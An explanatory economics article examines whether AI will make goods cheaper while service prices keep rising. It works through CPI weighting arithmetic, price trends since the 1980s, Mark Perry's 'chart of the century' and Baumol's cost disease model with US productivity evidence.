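# Whether AI would make goods cheaper while services keep rising in price

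## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Over about the past forty years, the prices of goods in the United States have tended to rise more slowly than the prices of services, and some goods have become cheaper outright. The FRED Blog's *Long-term price trends*, an explainer from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives clothing and toys as examples of goods, and education and medical care as examples of services. One question about artificial intelligence (AI) is whether it will widen that gap. A common answer is that AI will keep lowering the prices of whatever it can automate, while everything it cannot automate keeps getting more expensive. On this view, the falling prices will pull the average down, so inflation as a whole will slow, and prices in general may even fall.

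Those last two sentences contain three claims:

1. AI lowers the money price of the things it automates.
2. Other prices keep rising.
3. The average of all prices therefore falls, or at least rises more slowly.

Someone can accept any one of these and reject the rest. Cheaper production does not guarantee a cheaper product, because a firm may keep the saving as profit. *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that Max Levchin, chief executive of the lender Affirm, told a Federal Reserve conference in November 2026 that AI had cut the company's cost of developing new features by 80%. That figure does not show whether Affirm's customers pay less. Prices elsewhere also need not keep rising if AI proves useful in more kinds of work than expected. At the same conference, the head of Providence, a large non-profit health system, said that AI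 transcription was saving some physicians two to four hours of paperwork a day.

The step to the average is the least secure, I-know-it-when-I-see-it arithmetic notwithstanding, because spending responds to technology too.

Musalem, who heads the St. Louis Fed, describes two opposing effects of higher productivity in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of…* (2026). It lowers production costs, which holds prices down. But households and firms that expect higher incomes later will borrow, spend and invest more now, which pushes wages and prices up. Musalem argues that if the faster growth lasts, the second effect can outweigh the first. AI could then lower many individual prices while inflation went up.

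Public commentators choose different claims from the list. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen contrasts fast-changing industries, where prices fall, with slow-changing ones such as health care and education. He was already drawing this contrast in 2017 (Fortune, 2023). Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed), has been more interested in average prices. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, notes that Warsh had earlier promoted AI as a way for the economy to grow without worsening inflation. McWilliams (2026), in *The first victim of AI is the economy. Welcome to the 2030s*, goes further and forecasts an era of "mass deflation", with prices falling across the board. This is a rival forecast, since no group of prices would keep rising.

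### Price level and relative price

The price level is the average money price of everything in a chosen basket. A relative price is the price of one thing measured against the price of another. Suppose a haircut costs $30 and a shirt costs $15. The haircut then costs as much as two shirts. If the price of a shirt falls to $10, the haircut costs as much as three shirts. Its relative price has risen by half, although it still costs $30.

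Inflation is a rise in the price level, and deflation is a fall in it. Disinflation is a slowing of inflation, so prices still rise when inflation goes from 4% to 2%. Category deflation is a fall in the money price of one category, whatever happens to the price level. For example, televisions have often become cheaper in years of high inflation.

"AI is deflationary" can mean that AI makes certain products cheaper, which benefits the people who buy them, or that it will lower the overall price level, which is more worrying. Fortune (2024) describes the usual fear, a spiral in which shoppers wait for lower prices, firms cut prices and lay off workers, and the unemployed spend even less. General deflation also hurts borrowers, because their debts stay fixed in money terms while prices fall. Evidence that software or televisions are getting cheaper does not by itself show that the price level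 will fall or that these harms will follow.

### From many prices to one inflation rate

The Consumer Price Index (CPI) tracks what urban consumers in the United States pay for a basket of goods and services. The Bureau of Labor Statistics produces it in two stages. According to its *Consumer Price Index* handbook, the agency first calculates an index for each of 243 basic items in each of 32 areas, 7,776 indices in all. It then averages these, weighting each by its item's share of spending, known as the expenditure weight.

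For a single year the second stage comes down to a short formula:

inflation = (weight of A × price change of A) + (weight of B × price change of B) + …

The sum runs over every category, the weights are those at the start of the year, and together they add up to 1.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics illustrates weighting with coffee and tea. In December 2022, the weight for coffee was about $17.4 billion of spending, and the weight for tea and other beverage materials was about $9.6 billion. Over the next month, coffee prices rose 2.3% and prices in the tea category rose 0.5%. The plain average of the two increases is 1.4%, but the weighted average is 1.7% because coffee accounted for 64% of the combined spending.

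Now take a basket in which goods make up 40% of spending and services 60%. Goods fall by 2% a year and services rise by 4%:

(0.40 × −2%) + (0.60 × 4%) = −0.8% + 2.4% = 1.6%

Two-fifths of this basket is therefore in category deflation, but overall inflation is still 1.6%. Services also become about 6% more expensive relative to goods in a single year (1.04 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 1.06), which the 1.6% figure doesn't show. If goods prices fell by 4% a year instead, and service prices still rose by 4%, inflation would slow to 0.8%, which is disinflation. Goods prices would have to fall by more than 6% a year for this basket to show deflation. This arithmetic assumes that service prices keep rising by 4% a year, and whether they would is a large part of the dispute.

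A small category can affect inflation noticeably if its price moves enough. In the year to October 2017, energy had a starting weight of about 7% and rose 6.4%, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Relative Importance and Weight Information for the Consumer Price Indexes* attributes 22.3% of that year's inflation to it. But some categories are too small for almost any price change to have a noticeable effect. Computer software and accessories had a weight of just 0.03% in September 2026. If their price fell by 80% in a year, as though every software seller had Levchin's saving and passed on all of it, this would directly lower inflation by 0.024 percentage points. The indirect effect could well be larger, because most software reaches households inside other products, from cars to bank accounts, but it would depend on what the makers of those products did with the saving.

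The Bureau has updated the weights every year since 2023. The Fed's 2% inflation target applies to another measure, the PCE price index, which covers a broader range of consumption and weights the categories differently.

### Rising compared with what?

The claim that service prices "keep rising" is incomplete without a measure. Prices are commonly measured in money, relative to the CPI or relative to wages, and the same price can rise by one measure while falling by another in the same year.

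The price of medical care services, for example, rose 3.6% in the year to May 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index Summary* (2026). Consumer prices in general rose faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the increase at 4.0% on its chained index, which allows for shoppers switching between products, and at 4.4% on its index for wage earners and clerical workers. Medical care therefore became more expensive in money, but between 0.4% and 0.8% cheaper relative to consumer prices in general. Wages for all workers rose about 3.5% over a year, according to spring figures in Axios' *The messy interplay between AI, productivity and inflation*. The dates do not match exactly, but the price of medical care measured in hours of work hardly changed.

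One year of unusually high inflation is weak evidence about the long run, and over longer periods the prices of services have often risen faster than those of goods. Noahpinion's *Service costs aren't exploding anymore* describes a well-known chart by the economist Mark Perry, in which the prices of health care, education and child care rose faster than wages while cars, clothing, electronics and toys became more affordable. That pattern is not fixed. In a note that Fortune (2026) reported in May, Thomas Carroll of the investment bank Stifel called 2026 the first year in 65 in which prices of tech goods were rising faster than wages.

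Each yardstick suits a different question. The inflation formula uses money prices. Wages are the better guide to whether people can afford something, at least for people whose own pay keeps up with the average. A rise in average wages doesn't help somebody who has lost a job to automation. The CPI is the right comparison for relative prices, but it makes the claim about "other prices" almost empty, because whenever some prices fall relative to the average, others must rise relative to it. If goods in the 40/60 basket fell by 2% and services did not change, the average would fall by 0.8%, and services would rise by 0.8% relative to it. A forecast that services will outpace the CPI may therefore be only a forecast that something else will get cheaper.

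### Goods, services and what AI can automate

People often state the claim as one about goods and services, partly because official statistics come in that form. The Bureau calls goods "commodities". In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 7. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026), goods had a weight of 36.7% in September 2026 and services 63.3%, fairly close to the 40/60 basket. What falls on each side is sometimes surprising:

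| Category | Official group | Weight in the CPI |
|---|---|---|
| Computer software and accessories | Good | 0.03% |
| Educational books and supplies | Good | 0.04% |
| Recorded music and music subscriptions | Good | 0.08% |
| Gasoline | Good | 4.08% |
| Restaurant meals and other food away from home | Good | 5.29% |
| Purchase, subscription and rental of video | Service | 0.18% |
| Wireless phone plans | Service | 1.36% |
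| Hospital services | Service | 2.16% |
| Electricity | Service | 2.51% |
| Tuition, other school fees and child care | Service | 2.56% |
| Rent, including owners' equivalent rent | Service | 33.56% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CPI Seasonal Item Aggregation* lists the components of goods and services. The Bureau classifies them by type of product, regardless of how much human work they involve. A music subscription is a good, while a video subscription is a service. A restaurant meal is a good even though people cook and serve it, because the Bureau counts all food as goods.

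Software, phone plans and textbooks show the problem most clearly. Software is officially a good, but nearly all the work in it is writing and testing code, which AI already does. Much of what a textbook buyer pays for is writing and editing, and AI can do a good deal of that too, though publishers may not lower their prices. A phone plan is officially a service, but it runs mostly on equipment and takes little labour per call. Its price has behaved like that of an electronic gadget. The index for wireless service fell from 100 in December 1997 to 48.75 in December 2022.

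Manual work is common on both sides of the official line between goods and services. Continuum Economics, a research firm, points out that only humanoid robots could replace such work, and that these still need major advances in robotics and battery life. That applies to haircuts and lawn care, which are services, and equally to picking lettuce or cooking a restaurant meal, which the CPI counts under goods. Tax preparation and legal advice are also services, but they consist largely of text and calculation and look easier to automate with AI than the production of most supermarket goods.

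Shelter makes up more than half the weight of services, and most of it is owners' equivalent rent, an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. Rent pays largely for land and buildings, so automating office work has little direct effect on it. Medical services, tuition and child care, the usual examples of services that keep rising in price, together make up about 9% of the basket. The official goods category is also broader than the manufactured products people tend to picture as "goods". Excluding food and energy, goods make up 18.8% of the basket.

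The official totals are therefore a poor test of the claim. Gasoline cost 37.4% more in October 2026 than a year earlier, which raised goods prices for reasons that have little to do with automation. If AI made tax and legal advice much cheaper in such a year, the statistics would show goods prices rising and some service prices falling. That is the reverse of what the claim predicts, even though AI would have lowered the price of what it automated.

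## What have the prices of goods and services done so far?

The best-known evidence for the split is a chart by Mark Perry of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which admirers call the "chart of the century". It plots 14 consumer prices against the CPI and the average hourly wage, and the latest edition runs from January 2000 to December 2025. Human Progress' *Rethinking the Cost of Living with Mark Perry's "Chart of the Century"* reports that the CPI rose 92.6% and wages rose 131.1% over those 26 years. Ten of the 14 prices rose in dollar terms, while the prices of mobile phone service, software, toys and televisions fell.

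Global Markets Investor's *The rise in the prices of necessities this century has been massive* lists the seven largest increases as they stood in June 2025:

| Series | Change in money since January 2000 | Change in hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital services | +271% | +61% |
| College tuition and fees | +194% | +27% |
| College textbooks | +181% | +22% |
| Child care and nursery school | +152% | +9% |
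| Medical care services | +144% | +6% |
| Housing | +108% | −10% |
| Food and beverages | +103% | −12% |
| Whole CPI (to December 2025) | +93% | −17% |

The last column shows each price divided by the hourly wage, a method that Human Progress applies to Perry's data. The whole basket took 16.7% less work to buy in 2025 than in 2000 (1.926 ÷ 2.311 = 0.833). The entries for individual series are slightly low because the wage figure runs six months longer than the prices. Only five of the 14 items took more hours of work to buy, and the increase was fairly small for child care and medical care services. New cars, household furnishings and clothing cost more dollars than in 2000 but took less work to buy.

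The child care figure is uncertain. Visual Capitalist's *Charted* (2026) covers almost the same period and gives 185%, and three extra months can't account for the 33-point difference. The two figures probably come from different data series, but both show child care prices rising more than wages.

Our World in Data's *Explore updated data on how consumer prices have changed* has a similar chart of 12 categories, starting in 1997. Since then, tuition has more than tripled and television prices have fallen by 98%, though the statisticians who compile the television figure count better screens as price cuts. Day care and medical care also rose steeply. Housing and food rose less, cars and clothing less still, and toys and software fell.

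### Did goods as a whole get cheaper?

Prices of goods as a whole rose more slowly than prices of services, and only some kinds of goods became cheaper. The annual rates below come from index levels in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* and, from December 2019 on, in the agency's monthly releases. The goods total includes durable goods, such as cars, furniture and electronics.

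| Period | All goods | Durable goods only | All services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 to 2000 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| 2000 to 2019 | 1.1% | −0.9% | 2.7% |
| 2020 to 2022 | 5.8% | 6.6% | 4.4% |
| 2023 to October 2026 | 2.2% | −0.3% | 4.1% |

Between 2000 and 2019, goods prices rose by 24%, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' services index rose by 66%. Goods prices rose mostly in the early years. They were slightly lower in the second half of 2019 than in the first half of 2012, partly because oil prices fell after 2014. Durable goods prices fell by 16% over the full 19 years.

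The pandemic reversed the pattern. From December 2019 to December 2022, goods prices rose about 1.5 percentage points a year faster than services prices, and durable goods prices rose fastest of all. That increase undid almost two decades of falling durable goods prices. In October 2026, durable goods cost about 1% less than in 2000, before adjusting for inflation.

The gap between services and goods inflation has since reopened to almost two percentage points a year, slightly wider than before the pandemic. It was about the same size in the 1980s and 1990s, when goods prices were rising twice as fast as they did after 2000. The relative price of services has therefore climbed at a fairly steady pace outside the pandemic years, and whether goods prices also fell has depended a lot on overall inflation. So even if AI widened the gap, goods could still become more expensive in a period of high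 inflation.

### Prices that break the pattern

College textbooks are officially classed as goods, yet their prices rose 181%, more than the price of child care. The rise had stopped by the end of the 2010s. Textbook prices fell 1.7% in the year to December 2019, while consumer prices overall rose 2.3%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Educational books and supplies also shrank from 0.125% of the basket in late 2019 to 0.037% in September 2026, so students are probably buying fewer of them.

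Cars are manufactured, like televisions, but their prices never collapsed. New and used vehicles together cost 1.5% less in December 2019 than in December 1997. Their prices then rose 28% in three years and have hardly moved since. The overall increase of about 25% since 1997 came in those three years.

Food is the largest group of goods, and its price rose faster than the CPI. This is partly because food includes restaurant meals, which involve cooking and serving and have risen in price like a service. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, groceries in October 2026 cost 3.2 times their 1982–84 average, and restaurant meals and other food away from home cost 4.0 times theirs. The whole CPI was 3.4 times its 1982–84 average.

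Groceries look even cheaper when measured by the working time needed to buy them. Economist Writing Every Day's *Everything At the Grocery Store is On Sale Relative to 1980* (2026) compares the 24 grocery items with official prices in both 1980 and July 2026, and finds that each now takes fewer minutes of work at the average wage. Those 24 come from a list of about 150 and, by the blog's own account, may not be typical.

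Mobile phone plans are an exception among services because they have become much cheaper. But the price of landline service, which serves much the same purpose, rose 6.9% in the year to December 2019, while the price of mobile service fell 0.3%. Mobile prices have stopped falling for now. They jumped 5.9% in August 2026 alone, and in October they were 3.0% higher than a year earlier. Computers, which had been getting cheaper for decades, have also become more expensive in 2026.

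Housing rose faster than the CPI but more slowly than wages. It is one of several awkward cases, but a particularly large one. Rent dominates spending on services, so inflation in "services" is largely rent inflation, which has little to do with nurses' wages or teachers' class sizes.

### Have service costs stopped outrunning incomes?

In 2025 the economist Noah Smith argued in his newsletter Noahpinion that most people's reading of Perry's chart was out of date. His evidence is mostly about health care and college, though his article's title is broader.

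For health care, Smith relies mainly on the PCE price index, which shows health services becoming more expensive relative to other things until 2009, keeping pace with them until the pandemic, and becoming relatively cheaper since. Smith also divides median income by a health price index to see how much care a typical income buys. It bought less over time until about 1990 and has bought more since about 2012, so on this measure health care is now about as affordable as it was in the early 1980s. The quantity of care Americans receive kept growing, while health spending was no larger a share of national income in 2024 than in 2009.

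The date of the turning point depends on the index. In the CPI, which Perry uses, medical prices kept rising faster than other prices through the 2010s, as Smith acknowledges. They rose 4.6% in the year to December 2019, twice the general rate. Roughly half of that increase came from health insurance, which rose 20.4%, but doctors' fees rose only 1.4% and hospital prices 3.0%.

CPI figures since 2019 do support Smith. Between December 2019 and October 2026, medical care rose 17% and education 22%, while consumer prices in general rose 31%. Medical prices look restrained partly because other prices jumped in 2021 and 2022. But medical prices also rose more slowly before adjusting for inflation, by 2.3% a year over this period compared with about 3.3% a year for 2000 to 2025 as a whole.

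Smith points out that college tuition has fallen since the pandemic after adjusting for inflation. The published price also overstates what many students pay. After financial aid, private non-profit colleges cost less in real terms than in the mid-2000s, and Smith finds about the same at public ones. He attributes the change to weaker demand, since enrolment peaked in 2010. The slowdown seems to have come before the pandemic, as college tuition in the CPI rose only 1.7% in the year to December 2019, less than prices in general. In 2022, when consumer prices rose 6.5%, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the rise in tuition at 2.3%.

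Child care is Smith's main exception. He also concedes that the recent improvement has not reversed the large increases of the 1980s, 1990s and early 2000s. Relative to their incomes, Americans still pay far more for health care and college than Europeans or Asians do.

Service prices have risen 4.1% a year since the end of 2022, well above their pace before the pandemic, while medical care prices have risen only about 2% a year. Rent accounts for some of the difference, though prices for services other than rent still rose 3.7% a year. The gap between goods and services persists, but slow growth in medical prices has lately been narrowing it. This weakens the case for using hospital prices as the standard example of prices that automation doesn't lower. The slow growth also came before AI could have had much effect on hospital prices.

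### How dates, series and yardsticks change the picture

The starting year matters most for durable goods. Their index at the Bureau of Labor Statistics rose from 104.2 in early 1984 to a peak of 129.6 in early 1997, fell to 104.3 by early 2020, and was back at 124.0 in October 2026. Durable goods were therefore 19% more expensive than in early 1984, 4% cheaper than in early 1997, and 20% more expensive than at the end of 2019. Charts that begin in 1997, 1998 or 2000 start close to the peak, which makes the fall in manufactured goods prices look largest. There is no sign that Perry or Our World in Data chose their dates for that reason, and some of the most detailed CPI series begin only in December 1997.

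A chart with only two points per line hides all of this. Dror Poleg's *Service and goods prices since 2000* includes such a chart and notes that omitting the path between the two dates conceals volatility and timing.

Older editions of Perry's chart give a cleaner test because the method stayed the same. Scrollnewsy's *Cheap TVs and Exorbitant Education, Modern America in One Chart* (2019) reproduces the edition for January 1998 to December 2018, when hospital services rose 211%, tuition 183.8% and the CPI 56.0%. Tuition rose about three percentage points a year faster than the CPI over that period, but less than two points faster from 2000 to 2025. Hospital price growth slowed less, from about 5.6% a year to 5.3%, but general inflation was higher in the later period, so hospital prices also outpaced the CPI by less than before.

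The middle of the chart changed more visibly. The Washington Examiner's *Rising prices, global competition, and the chart of the century* presented cars, household furnishings and clothing as reassuring examples, because their prices had stayed flat or fallen in that older edition. In the latest edition, all three have gone up. Three years of inflation were enough to disprove a claim that a reader could have made in 2019, that manufactured goods do not get more expensive.

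Perry's choice of series affects the chart more than any of the dates do. The chart gives every line equal prominence, though the four falling prices together make up about 2% of the CPI basket and the five that rose faster than wages make up about 9%. Housing alone is 44%. The five steepest lines all come from health care, college and child care, and hospital services are counted twice because they are also part of medical care services.

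The chart omits other items that could have been at the top, such as car insurance. In October 2026 the index for car insurance was 8.5 times its 1982–84 average, compared with 6.0 times for medical care. Car insurance also takes a larger share of spending than hospital services do. Its price depends on repair costs, accident rates and lawsuits, so a chart with car insurance at the top would suggest a different explanation of what goes wrong in the American economy.

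The Texas Hospital Association's *The "Chart of the Century"* also accuses the chart of cherry-picking industries. It prefers the Producer Price Index, another official measure, which tracks what insurers and other payers reimburse hospitals and shows slower growth. The association has an interest in that conclusion, but which index to use is a real question. Selecting categories can also make price rises look smaller. FlowingData's *Mapping the rising cost of goods and services for U.S. consumers* (2026) criticises the US administration for publishing a chart of a handful of categories that had become cheaper over the past year, and replaces it with a map of all categories, sized by spending.

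Finally, how far a price has outpaced inflation depends on which index is used to measure inflation. The Pew Research Center calculates that from December 1999 to December 2025, prices rose 93% on the main CPI, 80% on the chained CPI and 77% on the PCE price index. Housing rose 108%, which is 15 percentage points more than the main CPI but 31 points more than the PCE index. Economist Writing Every Day's *Consumer Prices in the US Took About 27 Years to Double* (2026) reports that prices took 321 months to double on the CPI and 390 months on the PCE index, while average wages have doubled since July 2005.

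Service prices overall rose about 118% between early 2000 and late 2025, less than the 131% rise in average hourly wages. An hour of work therefore buys slightly more services than it did in 2000, though much less hospital care. Pew's figures for the median weekly wage imply a rise of only about 116%, almost the same as the rise in service prices. Goods prices rose 52%, so goods became much more affordable on either measure.

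Wages may not stay ahead of prices. MBA Newslink's *Chart of the Week* (2026) notes that consumer prices rose faster than hourly earnings over the 12 months to April 2026 and again over the 12 months to May, for the first time since the inflation of 2021 to 2023.

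## Why does uneven productivity growth push prices apart?

Outside the pandemic years, the relative price of services has risen at a fairly steady pace since the 1980s, whether inflation was high or low. The best-known explanation comes from the economists William Baumol and William Bowen, who developed it in a 1966 study of the performing arts. Baumol then turned it into a model of a whole economy in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967).

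Baumol's extreme example is a half-hour horn quintet. A performance takes five players half an hour each, or two and a half hours of labour, and critics and audiences would object to any attempt to use less. But if an air conditioner factory finds a way to use 10% less labour, the buyer neither knows nor cares. Teaching is closer to the quintet, because parents treat small classes as a sign of quality, so a school that doubles its pupils per teacher seems to offer a worse education.

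Economists following Baumol call industries like the air-conditioner factory progressive because their labour productivity (output per hour worked) keeps rising. They call industries like the quintet stagnant because their productivity rises slowly or only occasionally. Baumol treated the difference as one of degree. Recordings and broadcasts, for instance, let the same five players reach millions of people.

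### From wages to prices

Suppose factory workers become twice as productive and their pay doubles. Orchestras play no more music per hour than before, but they compete with factories for the same people. They have to raise pay too, or musicians would start to leave and fewer young people would train to replace them. Pay need not be equal in the two jobs, but over the long run it has to rise at roughly the same rate.

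The next step is from pay to price. If labour is the main cost, the cost of one unit of output is the hourly wage divided by output per hour, and the seller adds a markup:

price = markup × hourly wage ÷ output per hour

With a constant markup, a price rises when wages rise and falls when productivity rises. In yearly growth rates, this is approximately:

price growth = wage growth − productivity growth

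Each sector has its own productivity growth, but wage growth is the same in both. Subtracting one sector's equation from the other's therefore removes wages altogether:

growth in the relative price of services = productivity growth in goods − productivity growth in services

This rise in the stagnant sector's relative price is the Baumol effect. Baumol derived it for a more extreme case, in which output per hour stays fixed at *a* in the stagnant sector, while in the progressive sector it starts at *b* and grows at a constant rate *r*. After *t* years, the cost of the stagnant product relative to the progressive one is (*b*/*a*) × e^(*rt*), which rises without limit.

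Baumol also assumed that money wages grow as fast as productivity in the progressive sector. Under this assumption, goods prices stay constant and only service prices rise. He called it inessential because it affects only the price level.

### Twenty years in a two-speed economy

If productivity grows by 4% a year in goods and 0.5% in services, the relative price of services rises by about 3.5% a year (1.04 ÷ 1.005 ≈ 1.0348). The table shows what happens over 20 years, at three rates of wage growth, to the prices of a pair of shoes and a piano lesson that both cost $50 at the start.

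| Wage growth a year | Goods prices a year | Service prices a year | Shoes after 20 years | Lesson after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −3.5% | 0% | $25 | $50 |
| 3% | −1% | +2.5% | $41 | $82 |
| 6% | +2% | +5.5% | $73 | $145 |

In every row, the lesson ends up costing 1.98 times as much as the shoes, but the dollar price of shoes halves when wages grow slowly and rises by almost half when wages grow fast. Uneven productivity growth explains why prices move apart, but not whether goods get cheaper in dollars. That depends on how fast money wages grow, which depends largely on central banks. This would explain how the American gap could stay so steady while inflation varied.

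The 4% and 0.5% are round numbers for illustration. The gap between American goods and services has been much smaller.

### Who can afford the dearer services?

Over time, it takes less work to pay for the lesson as well as the shoes. If the average wage starts at $25 an hour, each takes two hours of work to pay for. Twenty years later, at any of the three rates of wage growth, the shoes take 55 minutes and the lesson takes an hour and 49 minutes.

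*Role of Intensive and Extensive Variables in a Soup of Firms* (Hosseiny and Gallegati, 2018) illustrates this with an invented example that measures prices in carrots. In 1900 a farm worker harvests 1,000 kg a year and a teacher has 20 pupils, so a year's tuition costs 50 kg. Today the farm worker harvests 50,000 kg and the teacher still has 20 pupils. Tuition has to rise to 2,500 kg, or the teacher would earn more on the farm. The price in carrots has risen fiftyfold but is still 5% of the farm worker's harvest.

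The economy as a whole can produce more goods and more services, though workers may have to move between the two. Suppose there are 100 workers, half in goods and half in services. If nobody changes jobs, after 20 years they produce 2.2 times as many goods and 1.1 times as many services. If about 17 of them move from goods to services, output of both rises by 47%. Services then employ two-thirds of the workforce and take about two-thirds of spending, which can look alarming in a budget even though the output of goods has risen too.

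This reassurance holds for people whose pay keeps up with the average. Suppose average wages grow by 3% a year and one worker's pay grows by 1%. After 20 years this worker earns 22% more, while the lesson costs 63% more. The worker can buy almost 50% more shoes than before, but about 25% fewer lessons. Retired people on fixed pensions would do worse. The loss is larger for families that need a lot of care or schooling, since they cannot easily cut their hours.

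Governments can have the same problem. Baumol wrote the 1967 article partly to explain why American cities were short of money. They spent most of it on schools, police, hospitals and other work with slow productivity growth, so the same level of service cost more every year. National income was growing fast enough to cover the increase, but much of it belonged to people and firms that could move to the suburbs if a city raised its taxes. Baumol thought this strengthened the case for federal money.

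Some services may shrink instead. Baumol expected services that people could do without, such as theatre and fine restaurants, to become luxuries, depend on donations or pass to amateurs. Large private houses with many servants had already almost disappeared. Most households may stop buying such services, and then the prices affect few people, though those households have lost something.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

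The simple formula assumes that workers can change sectors, that markups stay constant and that labour is the main cost. None of these assumptions is exactly true. The effect of dropping them is easiest to see in the two-speed economy with average wage growth of 3%, where goods prices fall by 1% a year and service prices rise by 2.5%.

If service workers cannot easily move, their pay may lag. If it grew by 2% a year while factory pay grew by 3%, service prices would rise by only 1.5%, and the gap in price growth would narrow from 3.5 percentage points to 2.5. Baumol doubted that such a lag could last unless the activity was dying out, because people would eventually stop entering it. That adjustment can take a long time when workers have trained as nurses or teachers, so the formula is a better guide to price changes over decades than in single years.

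Pay in services can also rise faster than elsewhere. In the model in *Job Polarization and Structural Change* (Bárány and Siegel, 2022), workers have different skills and choose the sector that suits them best. When manufacturing becomes more productive, service employers need more workers and have to raise relative wages to attract them. This faster wage growth would push the gap above 3.5 points.

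Firms can keep the savings from higher productivity by raising their markups. If goods producers raised their markups by 1% a year, goods prices would stay flat instead of falling, and the gap would again be 2.5 points. Competition makes it hard to keep raising markups every year. A single increase is more plausible, but it changes relative prices only once, while the difference in productivity growth changes them every year. A one-time increase of 10% in service markups would move relative prices about as far as three years of uneven productivity growth.

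Labour is rarely a service's only cost. A dentist also buys chairs, drills and software from progressive industries, and these get cheaper in relative terms. If labour makes up 60% of a service's costs and goods the other 40%, the service's price rises by 1.1% a year instead of 2.5% (0.6 × 2.5% − 0.4 × 1%). The gap between service and goods price growth shrinks from 3.5 points to 2.1, or 60% of its original size.

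Because nobody can make more land in a popular city, the Baumol effect is a poor explanation of rent, which makes up a good part of "services inflation".

The only premise Baumol considered essential was that an activity's technology, rather than historical accident, largely determines whether its productivity grows fast or slowly. This premise has held up less well than the arithmetic. One of his main examples of a stagnant activity was retailing, where he thought the gains from self-service, supermarkets and pre-wrapped goods could not continue indefinitely. *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* (Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, 2022) reports that American retail productivity grew by 2.12% a year over the postwar period, slightly faster than productivity in the goods sector.

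Duernecker and colleagues also compared 37 service industries before and after 1983. Twenty-two stayed in the same category, progressive or stagnant, while 11 moved from progressive to stagnant and 4 moved the other way. The 15 that switched made up about a fifth of the value added in services, so the grouping is fairly stable when industries are weighted by size. But an industry's past productivity growth doesn't reliably predict its future growth.

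### Evidence from American industries

Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested the model's predictions using regressions on panel data that followed many US industries from 1948 to 2001. This is a more demanding test than a chart of goods and services because the same relationship has to hold across many industries. Earlier studies had mostly relied on descriptive statistics, according to Hartwig, who applied Nordhaus's method to Swiss data.

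Nordhaus found that relative prices clearly rose in stagnant industries, which was Baumol's main prediction about prices. Real output in these industries also fell relative to other industries, so buyers did cut back somewhat on what had become more expensive. Overall growth slows as stagnant industries make up more of the economy, and Nordhaus estimated this drag at 0.27 to 0.89 percentage points a year, depending on the method.

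Most tests of this kind have a weakness, because errors in measuring prices also distort the productivity figures. Statisticians usually estimate an industry's output by dividing its revenue by a price index. If the index overstates the rise in prices, perhaps because it misses an improvement in quality, productivity growth will look too low. High price growth and low productivity growth will then appear together even without the Baumol effect. The size of these errors is disputed, but they may account for some of the close fit between prices and productivity.

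Newer data allow a check on the size of the effect. Duernecker and colleagues studied 63 industries from 1947 to 2019. They measured labour in efficiency units, which give more weight to hours worked by better-paid kinds of worker, and split the service industries into those with above-average productivity growth and the rest.

| Sector | Productivity growth a year, 1947–2019 |
|---|---|
| Goods | 2.05% |
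| All services | 1.24% |
| Progressive services | 2.35% |
| Stagnant services | 0.33% |

The largest gap in productivity growth is within the service sector. Productivity in progressive services, which include telecommunications, air transport and wholesale trade, grew faster than in goods. Among stagnant services, it grew 0.65% a year in education, 0.37% in legal services and 0.11% in hospitals and nursing homes. In restaurants and bars, it fell 0.50% a year.

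The timing also supports Baumol's explanation. The price of stagnant services relative to progressive ones rose throughout the period, and rose faster after the 1970s, about when the productivity gap between the two groups began to widen faster.

Across goods and services as a whole, productivity grew only 0.8 percentage points a year faster in goods. In the CPI, service prices rose 1.6 to 1.7 points a year faster than goods prices between 1984 and 2019. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and the productivity figures cover only domestic industries, while consumers also buy imports. Taken at face value, uneven productivity growth at home accounts for about half of the gap in consumer prices.

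The pattern is similar for hospitals. Their productivity grew about 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly than the economy's average of 1.53%, so the model predicts that their prices would rise about 1.4 points a year faster than others. Between 2000 and 2025, hospital prices in the CPI rose about 2.7 points a year faster than the whole index.

The model also implies that a price can rise faster than wages only if output per hour falls, provided that pay rises at the same rate everywhere, markups are constant and labour is the only cost. Service prices as a whole rose no faster than wages between 2000 and 2025, but hospital prices and college tuition rose faster. The Baumol effect alone can explain why hospital care and college did not get much cheaper in hours of work, but not why they became so much more expensive. Possible causes include falling output per hour, faster pay growth for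 hospital and college staff, higher markups and rising non-labour costs. Regulation and subsidy may have contributed to several of these.

Child care is a worse fit. US statistics put it in the social assistance industry, where measured productivity grew by 2.32% a year. At that rate, the price of child care should have risen much more slowly than wages, but it has risen faster. The productivity figure may be wrong for child care, because it also covers other kinds of social assistance and because many states limit how many children one adult may look after.

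Recent tuition poses the opposite problem for Baumol's model. In 1967 Baumol predicted that college costs would keep rising and said the rise was not a temporary effect of wartime inflation. His forecast was very good for half a century. Since 2019, however, education has become cheaper relative to other consumer prices, and Noah Smith attributes the change in tuition to weaker demand. In Baumol's model, costs set prices and demand plays no part. The slowdown suggests that colleges had more control over their prices than the model allows.

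### Do buyers switch to cheaper services?

If the price of live music rises, people can listen to recordings instead. How much they do so depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly buyers shift quantities towards products that have become relatively cheaper. An elasticity of 0.5 means that when a product's relative price rises by 1%, its relative quantity falls by 0.5%. When a product's relative price rises, its share of spending rises if the elasticity is below 1 and falls if it is above 1.

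Duernecker and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.269 between goods and services. Americans therefore hardly replace services with goods when services become more expensive, since a cheaper television doesn't help someone who needs an operation. The elasticity between progressive and stagnant services was 1.029, so when stagnant services become more expensive, buyers switch to progressive ones by just enough to keep the higher price from raising stagnant services' share of spending on services.

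People also spend a growing share of their income on stagnant services as they get richer. Before about 1970, this income effect was stronger than the effect of relative prices, and spending on stagnant services rose relative to spending on progressive ones. When the relative price of stagnant services began to climb faster, the two effects roughly cancelled out and the spending ratio levelled off.

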